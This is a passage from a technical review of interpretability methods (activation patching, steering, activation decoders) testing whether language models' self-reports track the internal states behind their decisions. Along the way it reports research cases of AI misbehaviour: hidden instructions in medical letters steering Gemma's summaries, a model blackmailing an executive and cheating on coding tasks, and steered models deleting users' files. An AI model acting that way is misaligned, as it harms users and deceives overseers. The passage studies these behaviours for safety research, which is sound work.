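In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams removed all detected mentions of being tested from two models' reasoning, and probes could still distinguish test-like contexts from ordinary ones (AUC 0.81 and 0.71). But each probe measures only the quantity the researcher chose in advance. Some newer decoders produce a description in words instead of a score. Patchscopes, for example, inserts an activation into a separate run with a prompt that makes a model describe what the activation encodes, while Activation Oracles answer questions about activations.

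*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) used a natural-language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B. The autoencoder has two models trained together. One, the *verbaliser*, describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

The researchers hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and asked Gemma to summarise them. One instruction, disguised as a style guide, was to leave out the diagnoses and write something reassuring. A separate language model, without access to the letters, checked for signs of manipulation. It detected them in 98 percent of cases from the decoded text but in only 4 percent from Gemma's summaries. In each test on letters with no hidden instruction, it raised at most 2 false alarms in 50.

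The verbaliser, a separate system from Gemma, writes the decoded text, though the text may read like a self-report. Gemma never receives the text, so it can't influence Gemma's decision, and how Gemma tends to describe itself doesn't shape it. But the verbaliser makes its own errors. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that it may describe what it learned in training instead of what the activation contains. It is also trained to write descriptions from which another model can rebuild the vector, which doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true.

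Decoded text is also a poor guide to whether Gemma followed an instruction. In another test, Gemma received a forged system message with an instruction to favour the drug nifedipine. When the message was in a letter, Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases, but the judge flagged the decoded text in only 7. When it was in a medical image, the judge flagged the decoded text in 15 of 19 cases, but Gemma recommended nifedipine in only 9. So in at least six of the image cases, the decoded text revealed an instruction that Gemma didn't follow.

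Another experiment can serve as a small mediation analysis, with harmfulness as the treatment, concern as the mediator and refusal as the outcome. Hauke and colleagues gave Gemma 20 harmful medical requests and 20 harmless ones. It refused 14 of the harmful requests and complied with the other 6. The text decoded while Gemma was still reading expressed a safety concern for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, all 6 of the harmful requests it complied with, and none of the harmless ones.

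Over all 40 requests, decoded concern predicts refusal, since Gemma refused 11 of the 17 requests with a concern and 3 of the 23 without one. But path *b* compares requests that had the same treatment. Among the harmful requests, Gemma refused 11 of 17 with a concern and all 3 without one, so *b* is negative. Three cases are far too few to suggest that concern makes refusal less likely, but they don't support the idea that more concern leads to more refusals. Concern could still be necessary for a refusal if the decoder missed it in those three cases. To test that, researchers would have to remove concern from the activations and see whether Gemma still refused.

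## Activation patching as mediation analysis inside the network

A probe can detect a safety concern in a model's activations but can't show that the model refuses because of it. Activation patching tests such causal claims by changing the activations. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the second run's output changes. In mediation analysis, the difference between the prompts is the treatment and the copied activation is the mediator, which the researcher sets directly.

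### A worked example with four runs

Take two prompts for the punishment game that differ only in the split, 15:15 or 20:10. For the outcome D, use the logit of "punish" minus the logit of "accept". (Logits are the scores the network gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities, so D is 0 when both choices are equally likely.) Let the mediator S be the activation vector in layer 20 at the last token of the sentence about the split. Suppose D comes out like this:

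| | S from the fair run | S from the unfair run |
|---|---|---|
| Fair prompt | −1 | 1.5 |
| Unfair prompt | 1 | 3 |

The values −1 and 3 come from ordinary runs, and the other two come from patched runs. The table contains everything needed for the effects defined earlier:

- The total effect is 3 − (−1) = 4.
- The natural direct effect is 1 − (−1) = 2, because only the prompt changes.
- The natural indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2 by the textbook's definition, which keeps the unfair prompt and changes only S.
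- By Pearl's definition, which keeps the fair prompt, the indirect effect is 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5.

The activation therefore mediates 50 percent of the effect by one definition and 62.5 percent by the other.

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of definition. If the model can only punish or accept, patching raises the probability of punishment from 27 to 82 percent on the fair prompt and lowers it from 95 to 73 percent on the unfair prompt. The total effect is then 68 percentage points, and the activation mediates 80 percent of it by Pearl's definition but only 32 percent by the textbook's. The network has not changed, but the unfair run is so close to certainty that even a large drop in its logits lowers the probability of punishment only a little.

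Running the unfair prompt with S patched in from the fair run gives the cross-world quantity directly. Researchers don't need to assume sequential ignorability for the mediator, because they set S themselves instead of comparing runs in which it happened to differ, and they leave the wording, the persona and everything else in the prompt unchanged. Greedy decoding made the regression impossible, but it isn't a problem here, because researchers can calculate the effect for a single pair of prompts.

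The effect measured on one pair of prompts isn't enough to show how the model usually decides. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated exact effects for single connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. Even when the effects are exact, a researcher who wants a general conclusion has to sample many pairs of prompts and report the uncertainty.

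The pair of prompts also defines the treatment, so if the unfair prompt uses harsher language, the patch may carry that language along with the unfairness. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

### Gender bias and the Space Needle

The method goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

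To measure an indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave one part of the network the value it had when the prompt said "man". Much of the bias ran through a small part of the model. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar design to look for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They needed three runs for each fact:

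1. A clean run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".
2. A corrupted run, in which they added random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle".
3. A restored run, which kept the noise but put back one activation from the clean run.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers had expected strong effects in the last layers, just before the output, but not an effect this early. Most of the early effect seemed to involve the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle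 layers store facts about the subject. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the experiment on Gemma 2 2B.

If the information passes through layers 14, 15 and 16 in turn, restoring any one of them could recover most of the effect. The proportions for different activations can therefore add up to far more than 100 percent, so the 8.7 points shouldn't be read as layer 15's 47 percent share of the effect.

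### States the network would never reach

Random noise is an odd treatment, because ordinary prompts don't contain it. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared adding noise with replacing words. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether a statement was illogical, then changed a few words to make the statement logical. The probabilities of the two answers swapped, as they should. When they used noise instead, the model gave both answers about the same probability, so the noise seems to have damaged its ability to do the task at all. An activation that restores the right answer after such damage may be repairing the input in general rather than playing a special role in the answer.

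A realistic second prompt solves only part of this problem. Patching S from the unfair run into the fair run gives layer 20 one vector that fits a 20:10 split, while later layers can still get "15" from other positions. No prompt would normally produce that combination. The pasted-in rating had the same weakness, but a reader could at least see whether the text made sense.

### Spare parts and combined effects

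Activation patching can miss a component that matters. Suppose either of two components is enough to make the model punish. If a researcher replaces one of them with its value from the fair run, the other still makes the model punish, and D hardly changes. The same happens when only the second is replaced, so neither seems to matter. Patching in the opposite direction reveals both, because copying either component's value from the unfair run into the fair run produces punishment.

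If the model needs both components in order to punish, the results reverse. Disrupting either one prevents punishment, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the extreme case in which every step in a series is necessary, so disruption finds all the components and restoration finds only the output. It also cites evidence that Llama 2 7B has several parallel routes that write the answer during written reasoning, so redundancy also occurs outside toy examples. Some backup components stay inactive until another one fails. These cases are a good reason to run both patches in the table above, which takes only one extra run.

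Single patches can also miss effects that depend on several components at once. When Vig and colleagues changed neurons in GPT-2 small one at a time, the separate effects added up to 4.0. Changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They took this as a sign that neurons reinforce one another, but their scale would produce a large gap even if no neuron altered what another one does. If 100 neurons each multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.05, their separate effects of 0.05 add up to 5. Together they multiply the ratio by about 131, for an effect of about 130. On a logit scale this gap would disappear.

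### Directions that work for the wrong reason

An activation vector holds many kinds of information, so a researcher studying anger would rather patch only the information about anger. The usual method is to pick one direction in activation space and copy only the component along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network of three hidden units to show how this can go wrong.

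For an input *x*, the hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals *x*. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is always 0, so the input normally affects the output only through the third. Suppose we run the network on 1 and on 5, then patch from the second run into the first along the direction that weights units one and two equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits that difference, adding 2 to each of the first two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit.

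Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives some milk to somebody, the right answer is Mary. The researchers trained a direction in one MLP layer to switch the information about which name came first. Patching that direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent on average, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, the effect fell to 13.5 percent.

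Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, in which case the patch would expose a real one. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they would expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to detect the problem without settling that argument. They proved that if a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction for the sentiment of a film review moved the answer three times as far as changing the review itself. They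 had trained the direction to move the output as much as possible. When they instead trained it to match the effect of the real change, most of the excess disappeared.

Anyone who reports the effect of an "anger direction" should also report the effect of the whole activation, because a direction trained to make the model punish will very likely make it punish.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

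Researchers often use many patches to identify a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to explain a behaviour. They may assume that the circuit they find is the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

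Some of the 85 probably differ only in connections that make no difference, so the count overstates the disagreement. A second result is harder to dismiss. The researchers proposed two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when patched. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 different placements overall. A patching experiment that confirms one account of a decision might therefore also have confirmed a rival account if anyone had tested it.

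Language models are very different from these toy networks, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained a network on up to four tasks at once. But the circuits found in language models aren't stable either. In the later work on variance, Méloux and his co-authors used a fast approximation to patching to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models. When they resampled the prompts, two circuits for the same task shared on average 56 percent of the connections that appeared in either one. With paraphrased prompts, the average was 80 percent.

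### What the patched state means

Patching shows where an effect passes, but it doesn't by itself show what the state at that place represents. In the worked example, S mediates half the effect of the split, but copying S copies everything that differs between the runs at that position. This could include the numbers, the size of the gap, a judgement that the split is unfair, and perhaps something like anger. The extreme case is the final vector before the output. Patching it transfers 100 percent of the effect in any model and on any task, because nothing else reaches the output.

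The research on facts ran into this problem. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the pattern Meng and colleagues found for facts also appears in grammatical tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". Many individual facts didn't show the pattern. The location may be real, but the patching didn't test whether it stores facts.

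A careful choice of prompts can narrow down what a patched activation represents. To test for anger, a researcher could take the activation from a story about a driver who cuts someone off and patch it into the game with a fair split. If punishment rises, information about the split can't be the reason, since the story has no split. A sad story of similar intensity would control for general unpleasantness.

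The researcher can also ask the model for a rating in a separate run and patch the same activation there. Kumaran, Conmy and their co-authors used patching this way to trace the source of verbal confidence. If a patch changes the rating but not the choice, the activation helps produce the report and has no detectable effect on the decision.

The opposite result, a patch that moves both the rating and the choice, can come from common input as well as from a readout. Even if the network computes the two separately, both computations start from the vectors that encode "20" and "10". Patching those vectors in an early layer has almost the same effect as editing the prompt, so both outputs change. The result is informative only when the patched state no longer depends on the particular wording or numbers, as with the story about the driver.

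### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Yeo and colleagues used patching to judge explanations that a model gives after its answer. For each question, they changed some words so that the answer changed. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value, in every layer and at every token from the altered words onwards, and measured how much this recovered the probability of the original answer. They did the same for the probability of the explanation's words. Their faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the two resulting maps of important activations, which is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

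The experiments used three sizes of Gemma 2 and 100 questions from each of three tasks. Chat models usually scored higher than the base models they came from. On the task of identifying illogical statements, the score rose from −0.06 for the smallest base model to 0.44 for its chat version, and from 0.39 to 0.51 for the largest.

A high score is weaker evidence than the word "faithfulness" suggests, because the model wrote each explanation with its answer already in the context. An explanation that mostly restates or defends the answer will depend on the same words in the question, so the two maps would look alike even if the explanation gave a false account of how the model reached the answer. A low score isn't conclusive either, because the explanation's map averages over all its tokens, including many that are only there for grammar.

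Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, distinguished the similarity between two runs of a model from the causal effect of the features they share. They had five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions directly and after written reasoning, and kept the questions on which both answers agreed. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in each run at the point where the model gives its answer. Then they removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

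Removing the shared features did almost as much damage as removing the same number of the most strongly active features, while removing other features at random had almost no effect. A control that matched the size of the change also had little effect.

But the similarity between the runs barely predicted the size of this effect. When similarity was above the median, the effect was also above its median 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A study that measured only similarity would therefore have separated faithful cases from unfaithful ones little better than guessing.

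The causal measure is a limited test of verbal reports. It shows that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning, but not that the reasoning *describes* those features. Some influential features never appeared in the text. In a question about Chinese folk art, one shared feature was related to exam-style text translated from Chinese, which is irrelevant to an argument about folk art. Removing features also differs from patching between two contrasting prompts. It involves no treatment, so the drop in probability can't be divided into direct and indirect effects.

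### Carrying the one

The clearest mismatch between a model's report and its mechanism comes from simple addition. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It used a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network to map which features contributed to the answer, then checked the main steps by changing features in the original model.

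The researchers found that the model adds the two numbers by two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. The other uses only the last digits, like a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

That explanation gives a correct way to add the numbers, but the network used a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people, but had to find its own way of doing them during training. This is the common-input structure, in which the question leads separately to an answer and to a textbook account of it.

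An intervention could distinguish the two procedures even without a full map of the circuit. Suppose a researcher patches only the last-digit route with its state from 31 + 51, so that it points to a 2. If the model really carried the one, there would be nothing to carry, and the answer should be 82. If a separate route estimates the size of the sum, the answer should be 92.

Yeo and colleagues' similarity score could easily miss the problem. The answer and the explanation both depend heavily on the tokens "36" and "59", so the two maps might match well. Explanations of a punishment or a recommendation are harder to check than this one, because there is no agreed list of procedures to compare.

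### Decisions spread over a long answer

Most of these experiments measure a single token, such as "Seattle" or "punish", but a refusal or a flattering reply develops over many tokens, none of which is the decision by itself. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend the method to such cases. They collect pairs of long responses that differ in one respect, such as verse and prose, and measure how strongly each component, for example an attention head, mediates the difference. They then steer the model through the strongest mediators. Across three models, steering through a small set of heads chosen this way controlled refusal, sycophancy and style better than steering through heads chosen with probes. This is evidence that mediation finds parts of the network that a correlation would miss, although a head that controls refusal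 could be responding to the typical wording of refusals rather than to any judgement about harm.

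## Steering an internal state and watching both report and behaviour

Activation patching copies a state produced by another prompt, whereas steering adds a vector the researcher chooses, at any strength, without changing the prompt. A researcher can therefore add the same vector at the same strength while a model rates itself and, in a separate run, while it makes a decision.

### Building a direction and setting its strength

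A steering vector is usually a difference of means, like the simpler kind of probe. For example, it might be the average activation for descriptions of bold people minus the average for descriptions of cautious people. This vector should point from caution towards boldness, but it will also reflect any other difference between the two sets, such as how often they mention gambling.

The subtraction gives a direction, but the researcher still has to choose a dose. The dose can be measured in standard deviations of ordinary activations along that direction. If the standard deviation is 2, a dose of 1 adds 2 units at every token. The dose can also be set as a fraction of the activation vector's average length.

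Adding any large enough vector will change a model's output, so researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular concept's direction, so its effect shows how much adding a vector changes the output regardless of the vector's meaning. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found a large effect of this kind when Qwen2.5-7B chose between a button that promised relief but deleted the user's files and a button that did nothing. The model pressed the harmful button in 3.5 percent of trials without steering and in 48 percent with a vector built from descriptions of pain. A random vector of the same length raised the rate to 35.6 percent, so most of the increase didn't depend on the vector's connection to pain.

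Vectors of equal length can also disrupt the model by different amounts, so in the main experiments Ferrara rescaled the random vectors until they changed the next-token probabilities about as much as the pain vector did.

### One push, two outputs

If the self-report is a readout of the internal state that drives the decision, steering that state should change both the report and the decision. If the report and the decision only share a common input, steering can change one without changing the other.

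Neither result alone shows whether the report and the behaviour depend on a shared internal state. A direction that changes both may combine two unrelated components, one for each output. If steering changes only the report, a shared state may still exist, because the method used to build the direction may have found something the model uses only to describe people. One such failure to change the behaviour is weak evidence against a shared state, but the evidence gets stronger if directions built in very different ways all fail.

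### Nine directions for risk-taking

Kocielnik, Song and their co-authors ran this test in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). They used four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and built a risk-taking direction in nine ways, which fall into four families:

- *Task instructions* (two methods): orders such as "flip as many cards as possible", or stated intentions to follow a gain-seeking strategy.
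- *Own choices* (two methods): no descriptions at all. The researchers ranked rounds of a task by how much risk the model took and contrasted its activations in high-risk and low-risk rounds.
- *Risk dispositions* (three methods): descriptions of someone who seeks thrills or bets large sums.
- *Big Five profiles* (two methods): descriptions of the personality that goes with risk-taking in people, such as outgoing, calm and careless, with no mention of risk.

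The researchers measured behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In the Columbia Card Task, the model says how many of 32 face-down cards it would turn over. Each gain card adds points, and a loss card ends the round with a penalty. In the balloon task, the model says how many times it would pump up a balloon that earns more with each pump but may burst. The researchers measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire and a second one about how likely the model would be to do each of 30 risky things. They read the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one.

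For each direction, they measured the *swing*, the difference in effect between a push towards risk and an equal push away from it, averaged over 20 variations in persona, layers and construction. They counted an effect only if the swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average swing of eight random directions. This is stricter than testing against zero, because averaging over many conditions can make a trivial swing statistically significant but doesn't make random directions any less disruptive.

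The table counts the combinations of method, model and test that passed. Swings are in standard deviations of the random directions.

| Source of the direction | Behaviour: effects found | Median swing | Self-report: effects found | Median swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dispositions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
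| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |

Steering a model to describe itself as a risk-taker didn't make it take more risks, even when the steering was up to eight times as strong.

The own-choices result is large but not very surprising. The researchers took those directions from the point where the model was about to give its number of cards or pumps, so they may mostly encode that a large number is coming. If so, adding one would produce a larger number, but there is no reason to expect it to change an answer about skydiving. An own-choices direction kept only 7 percent of its effect on the task it did not come from, so it hardly represents a general appetite for risk. The failure of the trait descriptions matters more for self-reports, because those descriptions were meant to capture that general appetite.

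The task-instruction vectors seemed to be the exception, since they moved both the report and the behaviour. To check whether surface cues were responsible, the researchers built twelve more directions for features such as task wording, large quantities and answer format, and subtracted them from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors then kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, which was within the range of random directions at every dose. The own-choices vectors kept 74 percent of theirs.

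The 32 percent figure may be too harsh. Turning over more cards in this game means taking more risk, so removing the cues about large quantities may also remove part of the real strategy, as the researchers accept. Still, they found no direction that reliably moved both outputs once the cues were gone.

They then added together two directions, one that moves behaviour and one that moves self-report. The two outputs moved together in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the outputs moved in opposite directions in 77 percent of cases (69 to 89 percent depending on the model). A steered model could turn over more cards while describing itself as more cautious. Much of this follows from having a separate direction for each output, and the percentages ignore how far each output moved. But a strong link between what the models report and what they do should have made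 it much harder to move the two in opposite directions.

### A questionnaire as the mediator

A mediation study could use a system prompt as the treatment, the questionnaire score as the mediator and the number of cards turned over as the outcome. Suppose the prompt is "Be bold and turn over as many cards as you can." In models like these, the first half would raise the score and the second half would raise the number of cards. More emphatic versions of the prompt would raise both, so path *b* would be positive and the regression would indicate that a bolder attitude mediated the effect. Yet steering the model's self-described boldness directly does not change how many cards it turns over.

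This is a common input, so correcting for measurement error would make the mistake larger. Finding no mediation would also be uninformative, because a state can drive the decision without the questionnaire measuring it. The own-choices directions changed the number of cards a lot but the score only a little.

A researcher who wants to interpret such a questionnaire causally should first find a direction that moves both the score and the choice after removing surface cues. Kocielnik, Song and their co-authors tried nine methods and didn't find one. They studied one trait in mid-sized models, using single decisions and giving the questionnaires in a separate conversation, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of the report's text.

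### Models in which report and decision share components

Training can create the link that these models lack. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) extended the earlier experiments on invented characters with random preferences. Early in training, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters made choices close to the assigned preferences (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports of those preferences hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

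They then trained small add-ons to both versions for new characters, and estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

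All the accurate reporters were built on the later version of the model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the difference could be specific to those two versions. A separate experiment makes that less likely. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports were markedly more accurate than when they also trained later layers. They suspect that a preference has to be stored in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanisms for describing things to use it.

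Model size may matter too. In their Qwen3 experiments, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learned the choices well, but the models' reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices. Kocielnik, Song and their co-authors used models of about that size, so larger models might behave differently.

### Reporting a state that someone put there

Steering can also test self-reports directly, because the researcher knows which state is present. Lindsey at Anthropic told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. The injected vector was the activation for "Tell me about [word]" minus the average activation for the same prompt with other words. A response counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it wrote the word, and also named the concept.

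Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the production models reported an injected thought. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only at much higher strengths, and even then in just 9 of 100 trials.

Injections might simply make the model more likely to say "yes". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites evidence of such a shift, and notes that models detect an intervention far more reliably than they identify it. Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. A bias towards "yes" is also hard to reconcile with the 20 percent success rate, because the model had to name the concept. But success depended on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses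 suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests something closer to a report about a decision. The researcher replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident. If the researcher injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer didn't have this effect. So the report depended on an earlier internal state, as a readout should, even though the model hadn't chosen the word.

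Ferrara's results on smaller models are much more negative. In the main experiments, Ferrara added vectors for pain, sadness or fear while Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In the next turn, the model reported whether anything had changed and chose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. Steering also changes the answer's wording, which could reveal the emotion. Ferrara therefore showed the model the same transcript again without the vector and counted only the vector's additional effect on the reports.

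Injecting the emotion vector almost never helped a model name the emotion. The tests of the two smaller models covered 108 combinations of model version, wording, emotion and dose, with 120 trials each. The models named the emotion with the vector but not from the text alone in only two of these 12,960 trials, each in a different combination. Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain in 2,880 steered trials.

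A probe at the position where the models gave their reports distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, so the injected state was still present. After a little training, the models could name the injected emotion on every new task. That training mostly failed to carry over to states it hadn't covered, so it may have taught the models a new way to put states into words instead of revealing one they already had.

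The pain vector also changed decisions. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B never pressed a relief button that harmed the user, but with it, the model deleted the user's files in 38 percent of trials and their photographs in 54 percent. In 1,212 reports with the vector active, the model never named pain or said that anything had changed. If we treat the vector as the treatment and the report as the mediator, path *a* is zero, and so is the estimated indirect effect. From this analysis, we would conclude that the internal state played no role in the decisions, even though the researcher had changed them by altering that state.

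The state may not have been pain. On prompts ending in "I feel:", the vector made Llama write words like "guilty" and "worthless", but never a word for physical pain. A model that didn't choose "pain" from the list may therefore have been right, though this doesn't explain why it usually reported no change at all. The sadness vector also led to deletions at least as often as the pain vector when the alternative was a button that did nothing. The effect was more specific to pain when the alternative was switching on a desk lamp. Qwen2.5-32B then deleted the photographs in 80 percent of trials with the pain vector, 29 percent with the sadness vector and 22.5 percent with a random vector.

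Asking models while the vector was still active made little difference at about the dose used in the original pain study. They named pain in at most 1.9 percent of reports. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8 percent of its reports about itself. But this is little evidence of introspection, because in a control the same steered model named pain in 38.3 percent of cases when judging the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The evidence was slightly better for sadness and fear, which models named more often for themselves than for the passage in 6 of 20 comparisons.

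Lindsey's and Ferrara's results are compatible. Lindsey tested larger models, mostly with ordinary concepts, and chose the layer and strength that worked best. Even with those settings, about four in five injections did not produce a correct report. For a mediation study that relies on one rating per decision, a model that sometimes detects an internal state is not much more useful than one that never does.

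### Reports about a hypothetical state

Asking a model what it *would* say in some state raises a further problem, because its prediction may follow examples in the prompt instead of the named state. Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, asked three open models to predict how they would answer if steered towards joy, anger, fear or calm. The prompt could include example answers produced under a different emotion. If the question was about joy and the examples came from anger, a report that truly depended on the named state shouldn't move towards the angry answers.

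Konrad compared each prediction's words with the answers the model gave when actually steered. The score is the overlap with the wrong emotion's answer minus the overlap with the right one's, so a positive score means the prediction was closer to the wrong emotion's answer.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
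| Actual answer under the right steering | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The predictions moved towards the wrong emotion in all three models, but even without examples the predictions were far from the actual answers. In a second version of the test, labelling the examples correctly brought the scores close to zero. False labels produced clearly positive scores in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen.

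Konrad also generalizes the three-mechanism example. For any mechanism that reads a hidden state, there is another that reads only the prompt and gives the same reports with the same frequency under one fixed intervention, so researchers have to vary the state as well as the prompt to tell the two apart.

The model was not steered when it made its predictions, so it had no joy or anger to detect, and following the examples was a reasonable way to guess. The results are a reason to be cautious about hypothetical self-reports, but the experiment didn't test whether a model could report a state it was actually in.

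### Emotion vectors that change decisions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that emotion-like directions influence a model's decisions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters experiencing that emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text.

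To test whether these vectors affect preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the steering effects correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted preferences before steering.

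The vectors also changed more serious decisions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work (2026), an early version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22 percent of test scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The same two vectors had similar effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly.

When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning stayed composed and showed no emotion. A mediation analysis that measured desperation from the written reasoning would miss its effect in those cases. The researchers didn't ask the model to rate its desperation, so we don't know whether a rating would have caught it.

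The vector may not represent desperation itself. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the stories describe situations as well as feelings, so a vector may encode the kind of situation that goes with desperation, such as running out of options. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that some of this confounding probably remains. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argues that the vectors change the output without the broad shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in animals. Neither objection undermines the finding that the vectors affect behaviour, but both matter for any claim that an *emotion* mediated a decision.

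Steering strength is a further difficulty. In the preference experiment, each vector was half as long as the average activation it was added to, and ordinary prompts may never move a model that far in one direction. Nor can effects at one strength simply be scaled to another. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. In Lindsey's experiments, strong injections made the model lose track of the question or write nonsense. Between 65 and 100 percent of Ferrara's high-strength reports had no usable answer, and another model had to interpret them.

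Even moderate steering with a well-labelled vector shows only what a state *can* do. To find out how much desperation contributed to blackmail in the 22 percent of unsteered runs where it occurred, researchers would need to measure how strongly the threat of replacement activates the vector. They could then rerun the same scenarios, keeping the threat but holding the activation at the level it has without the threat, and count how often the model still blackmails.

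## Confidence and abstention, studied by every method

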